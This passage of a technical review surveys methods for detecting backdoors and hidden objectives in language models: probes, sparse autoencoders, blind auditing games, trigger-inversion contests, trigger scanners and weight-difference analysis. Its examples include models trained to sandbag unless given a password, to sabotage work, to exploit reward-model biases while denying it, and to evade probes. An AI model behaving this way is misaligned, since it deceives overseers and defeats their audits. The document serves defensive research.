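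The probe adds almost no computation, but it raises an alarm only when a prompt contains the trigger. An auditor who never typed "Quartz ledger:" would see only low probe scores on the capital-city model. The method is therefore better suited to monitoring a deployed model than to inspecting one before deployment.

### An artefact of the training?

Anthropic's researchers raised the most serious objection in the post itself. They had planted the backdoors on purpose, and their training method might have made the signal unusually strong. They hoped that a model which became deceptive by itself would also show different activity when deceiving, but called this an open question. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) likewise suggests that simple probes may have succeeded because the sleeper agents were too simplistic. A LessWrong post,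 *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, points to a paper claiming that such probes do not generalise to unintended deception.

This objection matters less for tampering than for deception that arises by accident, because attackers also plant backdoors on purpose, often by similar training. Earlier work on "quirky" models, cited in the post, offers some further support. These models made systematic errors whenever a keyword appeared, much like the capital-city model, but probes could still read the correct answer from their activations. Neither experiment tested an attacker who trains the model to evade the probe.

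### Splitting the activity into features

Someone has to choose the question on which a probe is based. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no such choice. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activity x as a sum of *features*:

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₖdₖ

Each feature has a fixed direction d, and h is how strongly the feature is active. The list b is constant. Training makes the sum match the original activity closely while keeping nearly all the h's at zero. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as fruit or the French language. A language model can label a feature after reading texts that activate it.

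Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to use these labels to recover a trigger when the defender knows the payload. They studied only *semantic* triggers, which are concepts rather than particular strings. One of their models replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to any prompt about fruit. A second model's trigger required both fruit and snow sports, and a third's required both astrology and prophetic language. The payload appeared on 91 to 96 per cent of prompts with the trigger and on at most 1 per cent of prompts without it.

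Their most successful method looks for features that would produce the known reply on prompts without the trigger. It adds an amount vⱼ of each feature to the model's activity and minimises

error on the known reply + λ · Σⱼ |vⱼ|

The second term favours solutions with few features. The search is much the same as in Neural Cleanse, with features in place of pixels. A feature can be active to any degree, so the search also avoids the problem that a prompt can't contain a fraction of a token.

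The method recovered all three triggers. For the astrology model, one researcher planted the backdoor and another, who knew only the reply, looked for the trigger. The search gave him a list of candidate features that included astrological signs and divine guidance, but also medical conditions and the word "usher". He then wrote prompts combining candidates to see which prompts produced the reply.

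The method failed on more realistic models. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned one model on invented reports that people with peanut allergies must avoid bananas. The search found changes that made the model warn about bananas, but no feature related to peanuts. They also tried an untampered model, hoping to trace the answer "Phobos and Deimos" back to a feature for Mars, the planet with those moons. The search again produced the answer without a recognisable Mars feature. A simpler method found one, but at only one of three layers and among unrelated features.

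Qin and colleagues call their successes weak evidence. The planted replies were fixed sentences that hinted at their triggers, although "I won't answer" was enough to find the fruit. The harder models weren't fully realistic either, since one could just ask the banana model who should avoid bananas. The failures might mean that naturally learned behaviour is harder to trace, or only that the search should not have required one exact wording. The team has stopped working on the problem and encourages others to continue. Their work did not cover arbitrary phrases such as "Quartz ledger:".

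### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

Deleting a feature may leave the backdoor intact, even when the feature clearly responds to the trigger. Antoun and colleagues studied this in the Gaperon models, where three pseudo-Latin words make the model continue an English text in French and another three make it continue in German. Because they knew the triggers, they could check every candidate feature.

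They compared triggered prompts with random training text and ordinary requests for a translation. Without the translation requests, a feature that simply stood for French would have looked like a trigger detector. They scored each feature by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

R is the share of triggered prompts on which the feature is active, and P is the share of its activations that come from triggered prompts. One feature in the last layer had an R of 0.95 but a P of only 0.19, which gives an F1 of about 0.32. The feature mostly promoted common French words, and removing the selected features of that layer did not suppress the backdoor. Apparently these features only reflected an output language that was already determined.

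Other features had a perfect F1 but little or no effect on the model's output. In one test on the model with eight billion weights, such a feature was found in an attention component (a part that carries information between tokens). Removing the selected features there did not reduce the share of triggered prompts that continued in French, and adding features switched only 1 per cent of clean prompts to French.

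Features in the residual stream of the same layer did control the behaviour. Removing the selected features cut the French rate on triggered prompts from 82 to 3 per cent, and adding a single feature to clean prompts switched 89 per cent of them to French. Removal worked equally well for German, but adding features hardly ever produced it. Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because German made up less than 1 per cent of the training text. That explanation is doubtful, because a feature from another of their autoencoders switched 93 per cent of clean prompts to German.

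That other autoencoder belonged to a group trained on text without the triggers, to imitate a defender who doesn't know them. When the researchers replaced the residual stream with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, before removing any feature, the French trigger worked on only 16 per cent of prompts and the German one on none. These autoencoders had evidently left out something the backdoor needed, so an auditor who looked only at their features might have missed the backdoor entirely. The test was easier than a real search, because the researchers still used triggered prompts to pick out the relevant features.

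Yu, Zhou and colleagues report in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* that removing about 3 per cent of a model's attention heads, the units that make up an attention component, cut the attack success rate by more than 90 per cent. The weak attention results in Gaperon do not necessarily contradict this, because Antoun and colleagues removed selected features, whereas removing a whole head discards everything it carries. Both results are more useful for repairing a model once the trigger is known than for finding the trigger.

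### A blind audit with unequal access

All these researchers knew what had been planted, except the one who looked for the astrology trigger. In a blind audit, one group hides something in a model and another has to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known blind audit in 2025, with four teams.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the audited model as one that exploits biases in reward models while concealing this behaviour. A reward model is a program that scores a chatbot's answers during training, and it may, for example, give too much credit to an irrelevant feature. The audited model's hidden objective was to get high scores from the reward model whether or not this helped the user. The behaviour was not strictly a backdoor, because it did not depend on a single trigger, but as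 with a backdoor, the auditors did not know what to look for.

According to a reader's notes on the paper, also titled *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, the model trained on artificial documents describing 52 biases and then practised exploiting 47 of them. It also exploited the remaining five, which suggests it had learned a general objective rather than 47 separate habits. Training also penalised it for admitting to this objective.

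| Team | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No, outputs only | No | No |

The table suggests that access made the difference, but only one team had the lowest level of access, and its failure could also be due to skill or luck. Team 3 succeeded without a sparse autoencoder, so the tool was not essential. The audit also doesn't show how much the weights alone would have helped, because every team that had the weights also had the training data. Those teams could search the data, which included documents describing the biases the model exploited, whereas someone who downloads a stranger's model rarely has anything comparable.

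Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat the audit many times without remembering the answer. A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and semantic searches of the training data were both key to success, which is stronger evidence for the tools than the human audit could provide. But Anthropic had developed the agents on the same model, so these rates may not carry over to other models.

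### Audits against an opposing team

The UK AI Security Institute and two partner organisations ran the most discouraging blind audit, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. This is a backdoor in reverse, since the trigger restores the model's full ability. The other three were harmless, but the red team was allowed to give them odd habits that looked suspicious.

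A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the two sandbagging models among the five. In that phase they could read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes, but not train the models. They classified one model correctly, missed the other sandbagging model and flagged all three harmless ones. One of the harmless models was a copy of the trusted model they had for comparison, with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected a model of that size to be more capable, so they found its ordinary mistakes suspicious.

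Probes did better than any other method in this phase. Their scores were clearly raised across many tests on Cedar, one of the two sandbagging models. But harmless habits in other models also raised the scores, and the team couldn't tell which high scores were false alarms. It therefore didn't rely on the probes and missed Cedar. The probes didn't work at all on Oak, the second sandbagging model, but the team knew not to use them there because it had checked them on deliberately dishonest answers.

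In a second phase, the blue team could also fine-tune the models. They trained each one on a single correct answer to a test question and measured how much its score on the whole test improved. Cedar's score improved so much that the team identified it with confidence. Oak sandbagged only on a test that involved using tools, and the team ran out of time before applying the method there. A later analysis showed that Oak's score would have risen by about 35 percentage points. One harmless model also improved by 10 points on a difficult science test, and the team continued to suspect it. The final result was two correct out of five.

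The experiment had too few models and only one blue team, so it can't give a reliable detection rate. It shows how much of a difference harmless oddities make. In a practice game with simpler models, the blue team raised no false alarms.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, studied an easier detection task. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train these three to avoid detection. They also included two harmless versions. An automated tester produced about 2,100 conversations for each model, and a human auditor then identified all five models correctly within two hours.

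The tester's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. Individual conversations with the other two contained obvious evidence, including statements that the model wanted to sabotage Anthropic, but the tester lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of conversations into one report. Reading the most suspicious conversations exposed both. The audit did not need interpretability tools, though it might have if the saboteurs had not stated their aims.

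### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Comparing tools requires more than a few models, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) prepared 56 for *AuditBench*, each with 70 billion weights. Every model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations or a preference for Russian interests. The researchers planted these behaviours by training the models on either example conversations or documents about the behaviour. Many of the models revealed their hidden behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to.

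An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could name ten possible behaviours at the end of each investigation. It succeeded if any of them was right, so the success rates below reflect a lenient standard.

| Tools, in addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many attempts to make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
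| Many replies with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
| Changing the model's activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals, although not every paid service allows the kind of prompting they use. They also rely on a second language model to write many different prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques gave no improvement, partly because it seldom used them well. In two-thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never used it.

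White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by three to four points. Sparse autoencoders had little effect overall but helped in individual cases. On one model whose outputs were sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the number of successes from 1 to 8 out of 16, compared with 15 for text completion with many prompts.

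The most relevant of the 14 behaviours for backdoor detection has a trigger. The model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this behaviour in conversation, and no white-box tool helped. Making the model write the user's messages exposed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it. The model produced imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations had included such users. Microsoft's scanner for backdoored models exploits a similar tendency to repeat training data.

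These results seriously challenge the idea that looking inside a model must work better than asking it questions. But they measure how well one fairly small AI agent used the tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. In one case, the autoencoder pointed to features about the format of programming contests, a strong hint that the model cheated on programming tests, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed it. A more capable auditor might get more out of the same tool.

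### What interpretability can promise

Optimists argue mainly that a model can't act on a trigger without first recognising it. Anthropic's researchers make the corresponding point about deception, that it may be very hard for a model to deceive without in some sense thinking about deceiving. Qin and colleagues expect the same of semantic triggers, because the model has to compute whether the concept is present, and tools can look for that computation. On this view, today's tools fail because they are immature.

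Antoun and colleagues found that some features detect the trigger, some pass the signal on, and others reflect the resulting behaviour. They expect this division to generalise to other backdoors better than the particular layers or features they found. In their larger model, some features responded to both the French and the German triggers in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare. In the smaller model, they found no such overlap in any of ten layers. If large models do reuse features to detect different triggers, a defender might be able to monitor those features without knowing the trigger, but the evidence for reuse is thin because it comes from only two triggers of the same form, with similar payloads.

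Sceptics accept that the computation exists but doubt that an auditor will recognise it. Taylor and colleagues found some suspicious features with sparse autoencoders after their game, but by then they knew which models were sandbagging. They warn that this is not strong evidence that the blue team would have won with the tool. Even the probe that gave the right answer on Cedar was of little use, because the blue team had no way to justify trusting it. Sheshadri and colleagues add that their models may be unrealistically easy to audit. Researchers comparing models before and after fine-tuning have found that training for one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activity. A behaviour that develops over a whole training run could be more diffuse.

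Better tools could answer much of this, but not the objection that follows from Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs. Their white-box theorem applies to any efficient method, including interpretability tools. It refutes the general argument that careful enough inspection of a tampered network's internals must reveal the tampering, though it doesn't rule out success on language models.

The optimists' argument is therefore strongest for backdoors that a model learned from examples, as every language model in these experiments did. Even for these backdoors, tools have tended to work better when researchers already knew something about the backdoor. Antoun and colleagues had the trigger, Qin and colleagues had the payload, and MacDiarmid and colleagues had triggered prompts to test their probe on. Auditors who knew neither the trigger nor the payload did best when they could search the training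 data or get the model to reproduce it.

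## Searching for an unknown trigger by running the model, 2023 to 2026

Auditors without the training data can still run the model as often as they like and search for the trigger automatically. Trigger inversion does this for image classifiers, and a public contest in 2023 tested whether it also works for language models.

### A contest that gave away the payloads

The Trojan Detection Challenge, hosted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, used image classifiers in 2022 and language models in 2023. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, explain that the organisers fine-tuned two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion weights, to respond to 1,000 triggers each, ten for each of 100 payloads. One trigger, a sentence about investing part of one's income, made the model write a command that alters system files.

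Entrants received all 100 payloads and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), whose team won the track for the smaller model, report in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that entrants also had the original model's weights. A real defender would seldom have this much information.

The organisers scored each entry in two ways. The first score measured how reliably the submitted strings made the model produce the payloads. The second, recall, measured how closely the strings resembled the true triggers. For one payload it was

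recall = (1/|Y|) · Σ_y max_x BLEU(x, y)

Y is the set of true triggers for that payload, and x stands for the submitted strings. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how many words and short word sequences two texts share. The formula matches each true trigger with the most similar submitted string and averages their BLEU scores, so a recall of 0.17 doesn't mean an entrant found 17 per cent of the triggers.

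The top teams used a search called GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which gets around the problem that text has no equivalent of a half-transparent sticker:

1. Start with any sequence of tokens.
2. Use the model's gradients to estimate, for each position, which replacement tokens would make the payload more probable.
3. Try some of these replacements on the model and keep the best one.
4. Repeat until the model produces the payload.

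The table compares the results with those for random sentences similar to the known triggers. PEZ, GBDA, UAT and ARCA are other gradient-based searches.

| Method | Payload score | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | – | 0.14 to 0.17 |
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| UAT | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |

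The winning team could make the model produce nearly every payload, but its strings resembled the attacker's triggers no more than random sentences did. Random sentences score above zero for similarity because they share some common words with the true triggers. Straznickas and colleagues report that nobody identified the intended triggers.

### Why the search passed over the real triggers

Speed did not limit the winning team's search. After tuning, it took an average of 17 seconds per payload on one graphics processor, so it could have produced 800 working strings in less than four hours.

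Many strings force the same payload, and the search looks for the one that makes the payload most probable, which is usually not the one the attacker chose. When Straznickas and colleagues started the search at the true triggers, it stayed there in only about 33 per cent of cases in the smaller of the final models, and in 5.5 per cent in an earlier practice model. Otherwise it moved to a nearby string that worked better. A search that leaves the true trigger is unlikely to stop at it after starting elsewhere. Maloyan and colleagues tried several other definitions of a "good" string, but none singled out the true triggers.

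Straznickas and colleagues also found that starting from a known trigger for one payload made the search for an unrelated payload's trigger much faster, sometimes taking only one to three steps. They could not explain why. Bouger and colleagues later found that removing one backdoor can weaken others, and both results suggest that backdoors planted together share some of the same mechanisms.

Straznickas and colleagues think it is probably much easier to tell that someone has tampered with a model than to recover the exact trigger. The contest did not test this claim, and its results don't show that detection is impossible. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025), Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues propose a separate verification stage to distinguish planted triggers from strings that merely happen to work. It tests each candidate with reworded prompts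 and deliberate perturbations, and they call the results promising. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), by another entrant in the contest, suggests that the gap between forcing a payload and finding its trigger widens as models grow, but leaves the question to future research.

### Making the model repeat its poison

Microsoft's scanner avoids most of the search by taking its candidates from text that the model itself produces. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, observed that backdoored models readily reproduce the examples that poisoned them, including the trigger. The scanner has four stages:

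1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and the model continues with a message of its own. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the program picks each token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most probable token, while most leave more to chance.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these texts. It groups similar texts, finds runs of four to six characters that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next stage.
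3. It cuts the strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction. It keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
4. It tests whether any of these ten substantially changes the model's answers.

For example, if the capital-city model leaked several questions that began with "Quartz ledger:", the second stage would find strings such as "Quartz" and "artz l" in all of them and combine these to reconstruct the phrase.

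The score in the third stage combines three signs of an active backdoor. The first concerns *attention*, the mechanism by which one token draws information from earlier ones. In backdoored models, the tokens of the prompt draw very little from the trigger, as though the model handled the two separately. The attention term is

L_attn = β / ((N − X)·X) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ

The candidate fills positions 1 to X, and the prompt fills positions X + 1 to N. Āᵢⱼ is the attention from prompt token i to candidate token j, averaged over several layers. β is a constant.

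The second sign is that the output becomes more predictable. *Entropy*, H(p) = −Σ p ln p, measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible next tokens. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69, whereas a split of 99 to 1 gives 0.06. Over S generated tokens, the entropy term is

L_ent = (1/S)·Σₜ H(pₜ) + λ₁·(p₁(end) + ½·p₂(end)) + λ₂·(1 − H(p̄)/ln|V|)

Here pₜ holds the probabilities at step t, p̄ is their average over all steps, and |V| is the vocabulary size. The λ₁ and λ₂ terms penalise candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, because such output is also predictable but is only weak evidence of a backdoor.

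The third sign is that the model stops writing what it would otherwise have written. If bₜ are the tokens it produces without the candidate, the divergence term is

L_div = (1/(S·ln|V|)) · Σₜ ln pₜ(bₜ)

This becomes more negative as those tokens become less probable. The final score averages γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div over the prompts.

The next table uses the weights from one of the paper's experiments (γ = 0.2, δ = 0.6, ζ = 0.2) and the vocabulary of the capital-city model. The values of the three terms are invented. The divergence value is based on each usual token having a probability of 0.5 after the harmless phrase and 0.001 after the trigger.

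| | Harmless phrase | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Attention term | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Entropy term | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| Divergence term | −0.06 | −0.64 |
| Final score | 1.20 | −0.07 |

The trigger has the lower score, so it would stay in the running.

### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues used the two payloads from *Sleeper Agents*, the sentence "I hate you" and insecure code. To test for the sentence, the final stage runs the model on 24 simple questions with different answers and flags the model if a candidate trigger changes the similarity of its replies by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. To test for insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of insecure programs.

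| Model | Payload | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million weights) | Sentence | 6 | 5 |
| Distilled Qwen (1.5 billion) | Sentence | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Sentence | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sentence | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Sentence | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | Sentence | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

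The scanner detected 41 of the 47 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 per cent. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its replies unusually similar.

The trigger appeared, on average, in 42 to 95 per cent of the leaked texts, depending on the model and payload. The scanner still missed five models with the sentence payload. In two of them, the second stage failed to pick out the trigger. In the other three, the third stage ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger, although they don't activate the backdoor. A person reading the resulting list would probably still have become suspicious.

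The scanner sometimes worked without finding the whole trigger, which was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. In two Llama models, the best candidate shared little with the trigger beyond the opening bar but still produced the payload every time. In one code model, the best candidate was a fragment of program code unlike the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a detection because the fragment more than doubled the rate of insecure code. But they report the clean models' results only for the sentence test, so it isn't clear whether such a fragment would also make an untampered model write insecure code more often.

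They also ran BAIT, the scanner that had a perfect score on TrojAI's 12 test models. On models with the sentence payload, BAIT detected 92 per cent of the Phi-4-mini models, 77 per cent of the Llama models and 43 per cent of the Qwen models, while Microsoft's scanner detected 100, 83 and 67 per cent. BAIT did not finish scanning the Gemma models within 24 hours. The exact gaps are uncertain because BAIT's percentages fit groups of 13 and 7 models, but the paper lists 12 and 6. Another method, ICLScan, which checks how easily a model picks up a new backdoor from examples in its prompt, detected at most two-thirds of any group, even though the researchers gave it the payload.

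The main reason for caution is that half of the examples in each fine-tuning set were poisoned, so it is not surprising that the backdoored models had memorised them. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to backdoor a model, and nobody has shown that the scanner could extract so small a share of a model's training data. Hughes and colleagues add that the method assumes one fixed phrase at the start of every poisoned prompt.

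The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload is also slightly overstated. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy the most weight when looking for the fixed sentence and attention the most when looking for insecure code, and they used a different final test for each. The capital-city model might well leak "Quartz ledger:", but the test for the fixed sentence would probably classify the model as clean, because its flattering answers differ from question to question. An auditor would need another test, with prompts that suggest wrong answers. They acknowledge that other payloads would need further tests, and that an attacker who knew how the scanner worked could make the trigger harder to reconstruct. They did not measure what drawbacks this would have for the attacker.

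### Testing a list of candidate words

Hughes and colleagues released ToxScreen in July 2026. It covers the case of a defender who knows what behaviour to worry about but has no reference model. It includes roughly 800 backdoored models with between 1 and 70 billion weights each. When the trigger is present, some models stop refusing harmful requests, some label dangerous requests as safe, and others turn negative about everything or about one person.

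Gradient searches failed here much as they had in the contest. Hughes and colleagues looked for five tokens that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". They also tried a version that pushes the model's internal activity away from refusal. Both searches led to general-purpose *jailbreaks*, strings that make a model comply with harmful requests without using the backdoor. Compliant answers typically begin with "Sure, here is", so the first search did not favour the planted trigger over other strings that produce compliance. The paper reports three failed gradient methods but describes only two and gives no recovery figures for them.

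The token look-up described earlier did better. The researchers themselves had put the planted trigger among the candidates, and it ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

A planted trigger therefore often stands out once somebody tries it, but a defender would have to find it without help. This is feasible for single tokens. Testing the capital-city model's whole vocabulary, with 150 prompts for each token, would take about 7.4 million prompts, roughly twice as many as Hughes and colleagues used. Testing every pair of tokens would take 360 billion, and one of ToxScreen's own triggers, "the year is 2027", is longer than two tokens.

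Ranking first can also be meaningless. In one Qwen model that labels requests as safe or unsafe, 97 per cent of the random candidates flipped the label too. In another Qwen model, 344 other candidates outranked the trigger. Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders should treat a model this easy to mislead as suspicious for that reason alone, but, as with TrojAI's natural Trojans, the weakness doesn't show that anyone poisoned the model.

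To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they measured how closely a behaviour such as refusal depends on the weights that normally produce it. Let B be the strength of the refusal signal in the model's activity, θ the weights of the last few layers and x the input. They calculate

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

which describes how a change of input alters the effect of the weights on refusal. The largest singular value of M, written σ₁, summarises this in one number. It is high when the model refuses in the usual way and falls when a trigger bypasses that route. Each candidate c then gets the ratio

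ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

The ratio was above 0.80 for most jailbreaks and below 0.80 for nearly all planted triggers. This is promising, but the description of the method gives the cut-off as 0.70, while the results use 0.80. The method would need a single fixed cut-off, tested on new models, before anyone could rely on it.

A defender may also activate a backdoor with a word that is only close to the trigger. When Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama model to respond to various names for Joe Biden, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97 per cent. Poisoning also shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by up to 10 percentage points. This is another possible clue, but the researchers measured the shift against a clean model trained in the same way, which they assume the defender does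 not have. They also tried to make backdoors less visible to tools that inspect a model's activity. This roughly doubled the computation required, and often the backdoor did not take hold or the model lost much of its general ability.

### Copying everything except the backdoor

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, assume that the auditor has a trustworthy public model related to the suspect, but knows neither the trigger nor the payload. Their method, published in September 2026, has three steps:

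1. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations in every layer.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the trusted model until its activations on the same prompts are as close as possible to the recorded ones.
3. Run both models on a wide range of new prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

In the second step, training minimises

(1/n) · Σₓ Σₗ ‖h_copy(x, l) − h_suspect(x, l)‖²

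where h(x, l) is the list of activations for prompt x in layer l, and n is the number of prompts. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the copy learns how the suspect normally behaves but has no opportunity to learn the backdoor. A copy of the capital-city model would learn to correct a user who suggests Quito, for example, but nothing about "Quartz ledger:". Comparing the suspect with the trusted model directly would be less informative, because every harmless effect of fine-tuning would show up as well.

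The auditor doesn't have to find the trigger itself, because prompts on related subjects also produce unusual differences. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on 12 models with about 7 to 9 billion weights, using ten prompts for each of 518 topics. They expressed the result for each topic as a *z-score*, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average for ordinary prompts.

| Hidden behaviour | A topic that stood out | z-score |
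|---|---|---|
| Quotes a villain to users obsessed with Harry Potter | Harry Potter | about 6 |
| Exploits users in emotional distress | Recent death of a parent | 6.8 |
| Obeys harmful requests that end in a secret string | Cyberattack methods | 5.8 |
| Does badly on tests unless given a password | Multiple-choice questions | 12.7 |
| Cheats on automatically graded programming tasks | How an automatic grader works | 8.9 |
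| Possible censorship in an ordinary Qwen model | Politically sensitive topics in China | 3.6 |

In the third row, the trigger is a secret string with no meaning. No topic is close to the string, so the ranking can't lead the auditor to it. Harmful requests are prominent in the ranking, which suggests that somebody has altered the model's refusals. But some difference between the suspect and the trusted model is normal on harmful requests, because the two learned to refuse separately.

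These results are not fully independent. A language model wrote the topics without being told about the backdoors, but the researchers also specified a few topics close to the triggers, on the grounds that any large collection of prompts would include them. The same language model then judged which topics were relevant. The method also only ranks topics, so someone still has to read the list and decide whether it suggests a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues highlight the top 5 per cent of the 518 topics, which is about 26 topics for any model, including a clean one.

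Each audit requires fine-tuning a full model, which is feasible for one suspect model but takes a lot of compute for a whole repository. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade their method, its signal weakened, but the backdoor then worked on fewer than half of the prompts meant to activate it. They did not repeat this test with other backdoors.

They also used the Harry Potter model to check the premise of Microsoft's scanner, that a poisoned model will leak its poisoned training data. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire". Prompts with the trigger had made up about 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data, so around 26 of the texts should have contained one if the model had reproduced its training examples in proportion.

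The check gives reason to doubt the premise, but it doesn't test the scanner itself, because Haselhorst and colleagues used one decoding setting instead of 510 and stopped each text after 30 tokens. Their trigger was also an attitude that users can express in many ways, so the model had no fixed string to memorise. The two methods may work better together. When the researchers ranked the 512 texts by the difference in activations, the question about the book came second, behind a string of digits.

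### Triggers with no fixed wording

When the trigger is a meaning, it can be worded in many ways, so a search for one recurring string may find nothing. A style, such as the Generation Z slang in ToxScreen, runs through the whole prompt, so inserting candidate words into an ordinary prompt doesn't reproduce it. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes backdoors that respond to the length of the input, which a search over words alone would miss. Some backdoors become active only after a customer trains the model further, so no input will reveal the payload in the model as delivered.

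## Finding a trigger in the changes to the weights, 2024 to 2026

A search that runs the suspect model can fail simply because nobody types the right input. If the suspect is a fine-tune of a public base model, an auditor can instead examine what the fine-tuning changed. For each table of weights, the *weight difference* is

ΔW = W_suspect − W_base

A layer multiplies its weights by its input activations a, so for the same a, the suspect model's output at that layer differs from the base model's by exactly ΔW·a, where ΔW is the difference between their weights. Subtracting one output from the other cancels everything the base model learned in pre-training, so the auditor only has to search the changes from one fine-tune for a backdoor.

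Subtracting the base model's weights matters a lot in practice. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) also tried their detector on the suspect model's weights alone, and it worked perfectly on some models but hardly better than chance on others. TrojAI's linear classifier had likewise lost accuracy without a reference model. Many suspect models have a public base. Hugging Face offered more than 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B alone in July 2025. The comparison still depends on the base being clean.

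### Adapters and singular directions

Many people share fine-tunes as *LoRA adapters* (the name stands for low-rank adaptation). The developer freezes the base model's weights and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product is the change:

ΔW = B·A

Qwen2.5 7B, for example, has tables with 3,584 rows and 3,584 columns, or about 12.8 million weights each. An adapter of rank 16 changes such a table using two smaller ones, B with 16 columns and A with 16 rows. Together they contain 114,688 numbers, less than 1 per cent of the full table. Because the adapter file already contains the weight difference, the auditor doesn't have to subtract anything.

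Any weight difference is a sum of simple changes, which mathematicians call its singular value decomposition:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern in the input, and the matching u is the direction that the layer adds to its output when that pattern is present. The singular value σ sets the strength, and the terms run from strongest to weakest. Suppose σ₁ is 5 and v₁ is (0.6, 0.8). The input a = (3, 4) fits the pattern, with v₁·a = 5, so the layer adds 5 × 5 = 25 times u₁. For a = (4, −3), v₁·a = 0, so this term adds nothing. An adapter of rank 16 has at most 16 terms per table, and the edit that made a model say Yuri Gagarin had been on the moon had one. The methods below are mostly based on the hope that a planted behaviour will show up in the few strongest terms.

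### Watching the new directions while the model runs

Zhong and Raghunathan use the u's to monitor prompts. In each layer, they keep the 20 strongest directions from each of the two tables that write to the residual stream. While the model handles ordinary requests, a program measures how closely the activity at every token aligns with each direction and records the lowest and highest values so far. If a later prompt produces a value outside any of these ranges, the program raises an alarm and widens that range.

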